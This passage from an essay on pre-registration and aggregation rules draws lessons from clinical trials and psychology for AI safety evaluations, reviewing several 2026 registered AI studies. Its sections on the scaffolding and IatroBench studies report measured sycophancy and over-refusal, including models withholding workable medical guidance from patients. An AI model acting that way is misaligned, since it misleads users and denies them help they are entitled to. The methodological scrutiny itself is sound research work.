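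An evaluator who collects new data can use what the first results revealed without basing the verdict on those same results, which answers most of the third premise. The defence still holds when no new data are available or a decision can't wait. It is also a good reason to publish surprising findings alongside the planned score, but a much weaker reason to drop that score.

### Stricter and laxer switches

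Changing the rule after seeing the results can turn a fail into a pass or a pass into a fail, and these aren't equally suspicious. If a higher score means more harm, the worst prompt's score is always at least as high as any tail average, which is at least as high as the mean. Switching from the mean to the worst prompt's score with the same pass mark can therefore only add fails, while switching back can only add passes. A developer who wants to release a model benefits from extra passes, so readers have little reason to suspect self-interest if that developer adopts a stricter rule and reports a fail.

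The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do. If releasing an unsafe model is 20 times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one, holding back is worthwhile whenever the chance that the failure is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. An unplanned finding can easily meet that threshold and still be far from proof. Equally uncertain evidence of safety would be a poor reason to clear a model that had failed its planned test.

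Many pairs of rules have no fixed order of strictness, though. The ten-attempt score is stricter than the worst-prompt score for model A and laxer for model B. Switching from the worst-prompt score to the ten-attempt score would turn model B's fail into a pass, yet the developer could claim to have made the switch to allow for persistent attackers. Checking a developer's claim to have made the test harder therefore requires the scores under both rules.

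Switching to a stricter rule after seeing the results also produces false alarms, by the same arithmetic that produces false passes. Suppose a regulator assesses 100 models, of which 90 are safe, and each safe model has a 5% chance of failing any given rule by chance. A single fixed rule would wrongly fail four or five of them on average. If the regulator fails every model that does badly under any of five independent rules, it will wrongly fail about 20. Even if it also catches all ten unsafe models, about two-thirds of the models it fails will be safe.

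Some researchers have reasons to prefer an alarming result, because a finding that a model is dangerous attracts more attention than a finding that it isn't. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, shows how much the choice of rule can change a result. It re-examined replies from a model fine-tuned on a legal dataset, using a language model as a judge to score how well aligned each reply was. The misalignment rate was 26.87% or 42.00%, depending only on whether replies with the borderline score of 30 counted as misaligned. Replacing each score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, gave 32.71% either way, because few of these averages fall exactly on the boundary.

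False alarms delay useful products, push developers to make models refuse harmless requests, and make the next warning easier to dismiss. An evaluator who keeps looking for a stricter rule will nearly always find one that a model fails. In the ten-prompt example, both models fail if the attacker may try every prompt ten times, but evaluators learn little about a model from a failure that almost any model would share.

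It therefore makes sense to treat a late switch to a stricter rule differently from a late switch to a laxer one. A stricter rule chosen after seeing the results can justify a pause and a new test on fresh prompts, while the planned rule's result stays on the record. A laxer rule should not count until it passes such a test.

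## Pre-registration in clinical trials and psychology

Readers can tell whether a rule was planned only if the researchers recorded their plan before they had any results. Leading medical journals have required such records for about 20 years, and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a similar system for AI evaluations, partly because registration tends to reduce false positives in other fields. It probably does, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests, and the benefit seems to depend heavily on whether anyone checks the results against the plan.

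### Registries and analysis plans

A trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a trial before it starts, including the treatment, the patients and the outcomes they will measure. The best known is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government set up under a 1997 law. It dates each version of an entry and keeps the old ones, so anyone can see whether the researchers changed the planned outcomes.

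Researchers name one outcome, or occasionally a few, as primary. A trial of a heart drug might have deaths within five years as its primary outcome, with blood pressure and days in hospital as secondary outcomes. If the drug shortens hospital stays but doesn't prevent deaths, the researchers can report both findings, but they can't claim success on the primary outcome.

Researchers can name an outcome in advance and still choose later which of many results to report. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a registry entry that lists only a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, and the weeks when patients will fill it in. Up to 27 different results could fit this entry, such as the average score at week 12, the average change since the start, or the share of patients whose score fell below some cutoff.

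Trial methodologists have long known about this gap. A 2011 framework, later adopted in regulations on trial reporting, includes a "method of aggregation" for each outcome, such as a mean or a proportion. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) has the same item in its 34-point checklist for trial protocols. Ying and colleagues would rather treat the aggregation method as part of the estimand than the outcome, but they agree that researchers need to define it to limit selective reporting.

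The remaining details go into the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. These documents specify which patients the researchers will count, how they will compare the groups and handle missing data, and when they may stop the trial early. Many laws and policies still don't require researchers to publish them before enrolling patients. Psychologists often use "pre-registration" to mean depositing the analysis plan along with the hypotheses.

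### Registered reports

A registered report adds peer review before the data exist, whereas an ordinary pre-registration needs no one's approval. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers first judge the introduction, methods and proposed analyses. If the journal then accepts the study, it commits to publishing the results whatever they are, provided the researchers carry out the plan. The reviewers look at the paper again once the results are in.

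Researchers then have much less reason to hunt for a favourable analysis, because the journal will publish a null result too. The format also prevents the journal from rejecting a study because its results are disappointing, which ordinary pre-registration can't do.

### Fixing the summary before the trial

The closest counterpart to choosing an aggregation rule in advance is a guideline called ICH E9(R1). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, in which drug regulators and companies agree common standards, and Binette and Reiter adapted its idea of an estimand for AI. The US version, FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), isn't legally binding. It recommends that researchers define five things before they design a trial:

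- the treatments they will compare
- the population of patients
- the variable they will record for each patient
- how they will handle events that complicate the results, such as a patient giving up the drug
- the population-level summary, meaning the calculation that turns the patients' results into one figure for each treatment

Pre-registration should specify how the results will be summarized, because the choice of summary can change how effective a drug looks. Suppose a drug cuts pain by five points on a ten-point scale in 20% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The mean improvement is one point, the median is zero, and the share of patients who improve by at least three points is 20%. A company that could choose among these summaries after seeing the results could report the one that made its drug look best.

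Most of the guideline concerns events that complicate a trial, such as a patient taking an extra painkiller halfway through. The researchers can use the final pain score anyway, estimate what it would have been without the painkiller, count the patient as a treatment failure, or use only the scores from before the painkiller. Each option measures something different about the drug. Someone evaluating an AI model faces a similar choice between marking a refusal wrong and reworking the prompt until the model answers.

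The FDA wants researchers to start from the clinical question and work towards the analysis, rather than let a convenient analysis determine the question. Researchers should put the primary estimand in the protocol and describe the main analysis in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce it exactly. Their final report should label each analysis as planned, added while the trial was still blinded (before the researchers knew who had received which treatment), or added afterwards. The FDA warns that changing the estimand during a trial "can reduce the credibility of the trial".

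The guideline also distinguishes sensitivity analyses from supplementary analyses. A sensitivity analysis keeps the estimand and varies the assumptions behind the estimate, such as those about missing data. A supplementary analysis is any other analysis that helps explain the results, and it normally carries less weight. By this standard, an evaluator who reports a worst-prompt score alongside a mean hasn't checked whether the mean is robust, because the two scores have different estimands.

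Few researchers spell out their estimands. None of the 255 trials reviewed in *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* had a complete statement of the primary estimand, and in 31 of them (12%) the reviewers couldn't work out the summary measure. For adaptive trials, whose design can change as data come in, *Investigating estimand considerations in adaptive trials* found complete statements in three of 146 articles.

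Bi, Copas and Kahan (2026), in *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, reviewed 73 trials that assigned whole groups of people, such as schools or hospitals, to a treatment. In 46 of them (63%), they couldn't tell whether the trial's researchers wanted to give equal weight to each person or to each group. AI evaluators face the same choice between pooling items and averaging benchmarks. In trials, the choice matters whenever large groups respond differently from small ones. Only three of the 73 articles reported how many people were in each group, so readers usually couldn't calculate the result under the other weighting.

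Drug companies may be paying more attention to the guideline than academics are, probably because they need a regulator's approval to sell a drug. According to *Are estimands being correctly used?*, fewer than 1% of the 29,212 trials in a UK database had protocols containing the word "estimand", but 76 of the 81 protocols the reviewers examined closely had industry sponsors.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

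The most striking figures in favour of registration come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered in advance, two (8%) did.

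Twelve of the 25 later trials also reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If none of these overlapped with the two successes, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a positive result by choosing the outcome afterwards, which is almost the same as the earlier rate. The earlier researchers had room to choose, since seven of their 30 papers didn't specify a primary outcome.

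But other things also changed around 2000, and because registration coincides perfectly with the date, this comparison can't separate its effect from theirs. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some rival explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, so tougher comparison treatments are unlikely to explain the drop. They had more trouble ruling out the possibility that routine heart care had improved and left new treatments less to add. The funder had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. They say their design doesn't allow a causal conclusion.

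The primary outcomes in Kaplan and Irvin's tables of trials also changed. Before 2000, about half of the trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks. Later trials mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events. The table below sorts the trials by primary outcome.

| Primary outcome | Significant benefit, before 2000 | Significant benefit, 2000 or later |
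|---|---|---|
| Clinical events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Physical measurements and similar outcomes | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The success rate fell from 50% to 5% even among trials that counted clinical events, so the shift toward such outcomes can't be the main explanation. One or two trials could go in either row, but moving them would make little difference. Registration remains a good candidate, though 55 trials from one funder aren't enough to determine how much of the drop it caused.

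### Outcomes that appear and disappear

Registering an outcome doesn't guarantee that anyone will report it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires researchers to report each planned outcome and declare any changes. The team compared the reports of 67 trials with protocols or registry entries from before each trial began, and counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had declared the change.

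The 67 trials had 97 planned primary outcomes. Researchers reported 74 of them (76%) as primary outcomes, reported four as something else, and left out 19. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, or more than five per trial. They correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and one of four in the *BMJ*, although the *BMJ* figure comes from only three trials.

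These counts don't show how often the changes misled anyone. Goldacre and colleagues avoided judging the researchers' motives, and some of the undeclared outcomes were surely harmless. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies for the direction of the changes. In that review, a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and the eight studies that examined statistical significance found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials. The true share may be higher, because nobody outside a trial can see the outcomes that its researchers measured but never published.

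Goldacre's team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with an undeclared discrepancy, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received, and editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. The registries made these checks possible, but the journals had evidently not done them, and several showed little interest in the team's checks.

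### Positive results in psychology

Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, observes that nearly all the hypotheses in published psychology studies are supported. The results of large replication projects suggest that this is because the literature is biased, not because the theories are all correct.

*An excess of positive results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers, using the first hypothesis each paper tested. The result was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

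The gap can't all be attributed to the fixed analysis plan, because registered reports also remove the journal's preference for positive results. That preference alone could produce the gap. Suppose 44 of every 100 ordinary studies, all correctly analysed, had a positive result. If journals published every positive study and only two of the 56 others, 96% of the published studies would be positive. The two groups of researchers may also have studied different things. Many registered reports repeat earlier experiments, sometimes because somebody doubts the original result, which would make a lower rate of positive results unsurprising.

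A comparison that excludes registered reports gives a better idea of the plan's own effect. Researchers matched 193 ordinary pre-registered psychology studies with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same year. The average share of positive results was 69% in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and were more than twice as likely to include an advance calculation of the sample size needed.

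This is disappointing for supporters of pre-registration, but the two percentages aren't quite comparable. For the registered studies, the researchers counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. For the unregistered ones, they counted every result except checks and tests that the authors had labelled exploratory. That probably added many minor results and lowered the unregistered percentage, since studies that count only each paper's first or main hypothesis have typically found 79% to 96% of results positive. People who choose to pre-register may also be more careful in general, which would make registration look more effective than it is.

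### Departures from the plan

Ordinary pre-registration may do little because researchers often don't follow their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined papers that earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Authors had to deposit a plan to get the badge, but nobody reviewed it.

Of 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the authors hadn't fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or in the rules for excluding participants (12). A further 11 plans were too vague or too hard to identify for a comparison. Six of these left out the statistical analysis, which is the choice that registration is mainly supposed to restrict.

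The count is strict in that a typing error in the plan could qualify as a deviation, but lenient in that Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when the plan and the paper differed only in how precisely they were worded. It doesn't show how many conclusions would have changed if everyone had kept to the plan. These were also some of the first psychologists to pre-register, and later ones might do better. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, four papers, or 28% of the sample, had no undisclosed deviations. That share is higher, but it is based on only four papers.

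### Whether registration is worth the trouble

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the theory and the prediction. The theory that stress harms memory, for example, doesn't imply any particular memory test, level of stress or size of effect, so the researcher has to pick them. Writing these choices down in advance doesn't make them less arbitrary, and if the prediction fails, a defender of the theory can still blame the memory test. But a precise theory would leave so few choices that registration would add little.

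They are right that registration can't fix a badly chosen question. If model B's developer had registered the mean as its aggregation rule in advance, the pass would have been honest but still useless to anyone worried about the tenth prompt.

In *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, Lakens (2019) gives registration the narrower purpose of letting others judge how severely researchers tested a claim. The idea of severity comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if the claim were false.

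The trials that Goldacre's team checked had about 12 secondary outcomes each. A treatment that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on one outcome named in advance (the usual 5% error rate, half of which falls on the side of harm). Its chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one of 12 independent outcomes is 26%. A researcher who reports only the successful outcome could publish the same p-value in both cases, so readers need the plan to know whether that outcome was named in advance or picked from the 12 afterward.

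This defence doesn't require researchers to follow their plans exactly. One of the studies that Claesen and colleagues examined had 81 children instead of 80 because of a recruiting mistake. The researchers disclosed this, and it is no reason to think less of the result. Goldacre and colleagues also departed from their own plan by adding two outcomes at the end, one to allow a comparison with earlier research, but they disclosed the additions and gave their reasons. An undisclosed change to the exclusion rules is more worrying, because readers who don't look up the plan will think the claim passed a harder test than it did.

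Rubin, who had earlier questioned the usual solutions to the forking-paths problem, argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020) that registration is redundant if researchers explain their reasoning, publish their data and code, and show that their conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. He thinks readers then don't need to know the study's history. The last condition is the hardest to meet, but Rubin's case is strong when every reasonable analysis gives the same answer, because it then hardly matters which one the researchers planned.

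A published dataset does not show which outcomes the researchers left out. Goldacre's team could identify the 19 missing primary outcomes only because the researchers running the trials had listed them before the trials began.

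## AI evaluations that were pre-registered

AI researchers rarely register a plan before they test a model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". A few registered studies appeared in 2026, and several of them list how they deviated from their plans. Self-reporting is a weaker check than the one Goldacre's team made on clinical trials, because it relies on researchers to notice and admit what they changed. Still, readers can sometimes use these lists to work out how much a change mattered.

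### Six models and three scaffolds

Developers usually run safety benchmarks on a bare model, which receives a prompt and returns a reply. In many products, the model works inside a scaffold, software that calls it several times, gives it tools or divides up its work. Gringras, a physician at Harvard, wanted to know whether safety scores carry over from bare models to scaffolded ones.

The study covers six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A set of questions from Anthropic tests for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

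Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. With ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy may revise. Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, has the model answer each one separately, and combines the answers. After removing faulty records, Gringras had 60,112 scored replies.

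The plan, deposited on the Open Science Framework public registry, fixed the hypotheses, the main statistical model, the scoring rules and an equivalence margin of two percentage points. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which looks for evidence of a difference, an equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference big enough to matter. A scaffold therefore passes only if the whole 90% interval for its effect lies between −2 and +2 points. A researcher who picked the margin after seeing the interval could always choose one just wide enough to contain it.

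Models gave safe replies to 75.9% of items when they answered directly. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this rate by 0.8 points, with 95% intervals of −1.2 to −0.2 and −1.5 to −0.2. Both effects are statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent to zero under the registered margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4).

The results for each benchmark look quite different. The table gives the percentage-point change relative to answering directly. The benchmark rows count only items with a reply under both conditions.

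| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All replies pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Only four of the 12 benchmark results are equivalent to zero: ReAct on the first three benchmarks and multi-agent on the last. The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless in the pooled row mostly because a large loss on BBQ and a gain on TruthfulQA offset each other. Two of the three scaffolds pass under the pooled rule, but all three would fail if the verdict depended on the worst benchmark, with the same two-point margin.

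If each benchmark had equal weight, the map-reduce effect would be about −5.2 points instead of −7.3, which is still well outside the margin.

Some of the benchmark figures also average improvements together with regressions. Three-quarters of the prompts in the XSTest and OR-Bench set are harmless, so a model can raise its score by refusing fewer prompts of every kind. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, an improvement, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

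### Sycophancy under map-reduce

Map-reduce appears to have no effect on the sycophancy benchmark, where the share of replies that resist the user's opinion goes from 33.8% to 34.2%. The figures for the five models with valid data are less reassuring.

| Model | Resists when answering directly | Resists under map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
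| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Each model answered about 500 items per condition, so the changes for Opus and Llama are both more than five standard errors from zero. Picking the two most extreme models can't explain changes that large. A company that used Opus inside this scaffold would get a much more sycophantic product than the pooled result suggests.

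The plan did allow for this kind of finding, because it included a test of whether the scaffolds affect different models differently, and they very clearly did. It also included four narrower predictions. Gringras reports that only one held, the prediction that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy. One of the three that failed was that scaffolds wouldn't affect TruthfulQA, where map-reduce caused the largest drop in the study.

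Part of that drop occurs because the benchmark is multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually omits the answer options when it splits a question into sub-questions. Gringras found traces of the options in only eight of 423 sub-question prompts. Restoring the options on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. The registered result is an accurate measurement, but it partly reflects a harder test rather than a less safe model. Registering the analysis did not prevent this problem, and finding it took an extra experiment.

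Gringras also estimated how reliable a single composite safety score would be. The reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more consistently models keep their relative positions when the evaluator switches to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Excluding the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58, and keeping the faulty records lowers it to 0.00.

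Gringras concludes that developers shouldn't base release decisions on a composite score. The interval supports only the weaker claim that five models are too few to tell whether the composite is reliable. The advice is still sensible, because anyone who wants to use a composite this way should first show that it is reliable.

### What changed after registration

The October 2026 version of the paper has a table of deviations with nine entries. Four concern points where the study now follows the plan, such as the tools available to ReAct. The table below lists the other five and the replaced benchmark, which the paper discloses outside its own table.

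| Planned | Done | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with a separate baseline for each item | Simpler regression with errors clustered by item | Unknown |
| Sycophancy items that turned out to test factual knowledge | New sycophancy items, registered in an addendum | Source of the −16.8 and +18.8 results |
| Five models | Six, with Mistral Large 2 added | Small for map-reduce, large for the other two scaffolds |
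| Longer output limit for scaffolds | Same limit throughout, by mistake | Unknown |
| No restriction to short prompts | Short versions only in the main analysis | Unknown |
| Specification curve with about 1,000 to 2,000 combinations | Curves with 18 and 384 combinations | Fewer choices tested |

Replacing the sycophancy benchmark is the easiest change to defend, because the registered items didn't measure sycophancy. They asked models questions such as whether they use a self-attention mechanism. Gringras noticed this after data collection had begun, registered a replacement and kept the old items as a control.

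The new regression is harder to assess because it doesn't estimate quite the same quantity as the registered one. The registered model estimates how a scaffold changes the odds of a safe reply to a given item, while the replacement estimates the change in odds across items. Gringras didn't fit both, so the difference between their estimates is unknown. The map-reduce effect is so large that the choice of model hardly matters. The other two effects are only modestly significant (p = 0.017 for each) and could easily depend on that choice.

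The pooled effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold seem to depend on the added model, Mistral Large 2, which lost 2.8 points with ReAct and 3.9 with the multi-agent scaffold, more than almost any other model. A rough calculation from the published figures for each model suggests that, with only the five registered models, both effects would shrink from −0.8 to between −0.2 and −0.3 points, while map-reduce would stay at about −7.5. The results would still support the conclusion that the first two scaffolds make little difference, but probably not the claim that they do slight harm. Gringras similarly found that both effects lose their significance when either Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 is left out.

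Gringras also undid one deviation from the plan, and this is the best evidence in the study that the plan was useful. The plan specified that a language model would judge whether replies to the XSTest and OR-Bench items were refusals, but an earlier version of the paper searched the replies for keywords instead. The two methods agreed only moderately, and relying on keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. One estimate for DeepSeek went from −14.2 points with keywords to +3.6 with the judge. Although the plan didn't prevent the earlier version from using the wrong method, it had established the right one before anyone knew what difference the choice would make.

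### Twenty-nine choices and two curves

Gringras listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom in advance, covering scoring, data, statistics and model set-up. Gringras also promised a specification curve, which shows the result under every combination in a stated set of defensible choices.

The main curve varies only which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or drop them, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Map-reduce significantly reduces safety in all 18. The larger, exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 combinations. Map-reduce appears in 256 of these and reduces safety in 249, significantly in 233.

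This makes the map-reduce finding about as solid as a finding of this kind can be. The multi-agent finding is less solid. In the main analysis, the multi-agent scaffold is slightly but significantly less safe than answering directly, but 74.2% of the combinations in the exploratory curve show it to be significantly safer. Someone who chose the analysis after seeing the data could have reported either result.

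All 18 combinations pool the replies, so the main curve doesn't show what happens when the aggregation rule changes. The worst-benchmark comparison shows that changing the rule can reverse the conclusion for two of the three scaffolds.

### Blank replies in IatroBench

Handling unusable replies caused more trouble in a second registered study by the same researcher. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote 60 medical scenarios and collected ten replies to each from six models. Most scenarios set helpfulness against caution. In one, a patient who is running out of a sedative and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks asks how to reduce the dose safely. The main outcome is omission harm, scored from 0 for a reply that offers a workable way forward to 4 for a complete refusal to engage.

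The first hypothesis was that every model withholds too much. A model counted as withholding too much if its median omission harm was significantly above 0.5. The plan was to average the scores within each scenario and exclude blank replies. The published test instead uses individual replies and scores each blank one as 4.

| | Registered rule | Rule as run |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Scenario averages | Individual replies |
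| Blank replies | Excluded | Scored 4, the most severe |
| Models that meet the criterion | Five of six | Six of six |
| p-value for GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.00003 |

GPT-5.2 is the model that moves to the other side of the comparison when blank responses are excluded, because it produced them. They make up only 18 of its 125 scores but about half of its total omission harm. Excluding them lowers its mean from 1.13 to 0.64.

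The switch from scenarios to replies also made the test's p-value too small, because replies to the same scenario aren't independent. Eighteen of the 60 scenarios have five scored replies per model and the other 42 have at most one, so 30% of the scenarios provide 69% of the scores. This uneven weighting changes each model's average by no more than 0.10. The published figures don't show how much of the change in GPT-5.2's p-value came from treating replies as independent and how much came from the blanks.

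Counting a blank as severe harm is reasonable, since a patient who receives an empty message gets no help. But the output limit that Gringras set may have caused the blanks, since 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 blank replies in the main run had used all of it. In the scaffolding study, Gringras followed that study's registered rule and dropped 625 blank replies. Both treatments are defensible, so readers have good reason to prefer the one the researcher chose in advance, which gives a result of five models out of six.

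Counting the same 18 blank replies reverses another finding. Many of the scenarios come in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor, and Gringras measured how much more the models withheld from the patient. For GPT-5.2, the gap is −0.52 with the blank replies included, which suggests that it withholds more from doctors. With them excluded, the gap is +0.41, in line with the other five models. Seventeen of the 18 blank replies were to doctors.

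Gringras reports both the registered result and the other one, so the change won't mislead anyone who reads the details. The paper's summary of its hypotheses still marks this hypothesis as supported, with a footnote. The headline p-value for the gap between patients and doctors (0.003, averaged over five models) also comes from a test that wasn't in the plan. The registered tests, one per model, were significant for three of the five models.

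Other deviations from the plan could matter more than the blanks. The plan called for Claude Opus 4.6 to score every reply from the main run using a detailed marking protocol, and for the analysis to exclude pilot data. Opus scored only 245 of the 3,600 main replies, and its other 540 scores came from a pilot. The plan also required comparing Opus's scores with physicians' scores and revising the protocol if they agreed poorly, but Gringras didn't carry out this check.

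That is a serious gap because the finding depends heavily on the scorer. On 767 replies that both scored, Opus gave an average omission harm of 1.06 and a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave 0.15, far below the criterion of 0.5. Two physicians who used Gemini's marking scheme mostly sided with Gemini. But that scheme, unlike Opus's, caps the harm score at 1 if the reply offers any workable option, such as going to an emergency department. Gringras argues that this cap hides real harm. Gringras may well be right, but the disagreement is about what counts as harm, which can't be resolved from the plan or the data.

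The plan also set two pass criteria for one hypothesis, which concerned six control scenarios in which caution is the correct response. The target was an average omission harm of 1 or less, but a separate decision rule required the upper end of the confidence interval to be 1.5 or less. The average was 1.15, with an upper end of 1.37, so the models missed the target and met the rule. Gringras discloses both results and counts the hypothesis as supported. When results fall between two criteria like this, the researcher is nearly as free to choose the verdict as if the plan had named none.

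### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site, addresses the concern that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The study is closer to a clinical trial than to a benchmark. It randomly assigned 153 people without laboratory experience to use language models or only the internet while attempting tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

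The registered primary outcome was completing the workflow. Of the people with AI help, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without (p = 0.759). After the trial, the researchers combined the results of the separate tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The primary outcome leans towards AI being slightly unhelpful and the pooled estimate towards it being useful, but the two are compatible. Only nine people completed the workflow, so the primary outcome is consistent with anything from AI help cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The pooled estimate is more precise because it draws on many more successes, but it is also consistent with no effect.

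Workflow completion and success at individual steps also measure different things. Completing a workflow is like pass^k, except that every step must succeed instead of every attempt. If AI help multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of two independent steps, the chance of completing both would roughly double. Completing the workflow is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but there were so few completions that it was a poor way to detect a moderate effect.

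Registration was valuable here because a developer would prefer to report that AI made no difference, while someone campaigning for tighter rules would prefer to report a 40% improvement. The plan shows that the first was the main test and the second an afterthought. The null result doesn't prove safety, though, and the models in the trial date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than those of late 2026.

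### Predictions tested on held-back data

Researchers who work with benchmarks can explore part of their data freely and register predictions for the rest. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. After analysing the first part of the data, the researchers wrote down 13 expected outcomes, most with numerical limits, and then scored the second part once.

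Nine of the predicted outcomes held, one held partly and three didn't. The nine included the central finding, that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI systems in general.

One of the failures involved a method that predicts a model's behaviour from how it acts in new scenarios written by a language model. Showing the scenario writer the real test questions improved the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour by 0.22 in the first part of the data, but made no difference (−0.01) in the held-back part. Without the held-back data, Blandfort and Pawar could have published the improvement as a finding.

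Nine of the 13 predictions held, but that count slightly overstates their accuracy because some of the limits were generous. For instance, the researchers predicted that the correlation between models' plain descriptions of themselves and their behaviour would be at most 0.17, and it was 0.03. Another prediction held only because the plan fixed which evaluations to average. The limit for the scenario method without the real questions was 0.12, and its average over the eight registered evaluations was 0.105. The paper's main results table includes a ninth evaluation, which raises the average to 0.14, so the prediction would have failed if that evaluation had been counted.

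Blandfort and Pawar kept the plan in their own code repository instead of an independent registry, so readers have to trust the repository's history for the plan's date.

### One missed step

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, report four registered studies of harnesses, their term for everything around a model that affects its score, such as the prompts, the output limit and the code that reads the answers. In the second study, automatic searches for better prompts raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, on questions about ageing by about 34 points, from 20.3% to 54.0% or 54.5%, depending on the search. Those final scores are barely higher than the 53.9% the model would get by giving the same answer every time, if that answer were the one most often correct.

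The registered tests in that study compared the searched prompts only with the model's original performance, so Xu and Chen treated the comparison with a constant answer as descriptive. They then registered that comparison as a hypothesis for the third study, which used other models and benchmarks. This time the searched prompts beat the constant answer on one benchmark, FPB. Gelman and Loken recommend registering a follow-up test for unexpected findings, and Xu and Chen started theirs less than three weeks after the second study began.

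In the fourth study, Xu and Chen tested whether these searches drift towards a constant answer when one answer is much more common in the data. They froze the study's plan on 3 November 2026 but failed to commit a set of digital fingerprints, which they call render hashes, before the first run on their replication data. Because of this one deviation, they present all of the study's results as descriptive. The other three studies keep their status.

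This is unusually strict, since a missing fingerprint doesn't mean that anything improper happened. There was also no strong claim to give up, because all eight intervals for the effect on balanced accuracy, which weights the rare and the common answer equally, included zero. A researcher with a striking result would have found the same decision much harder.

### How typical are these studies?

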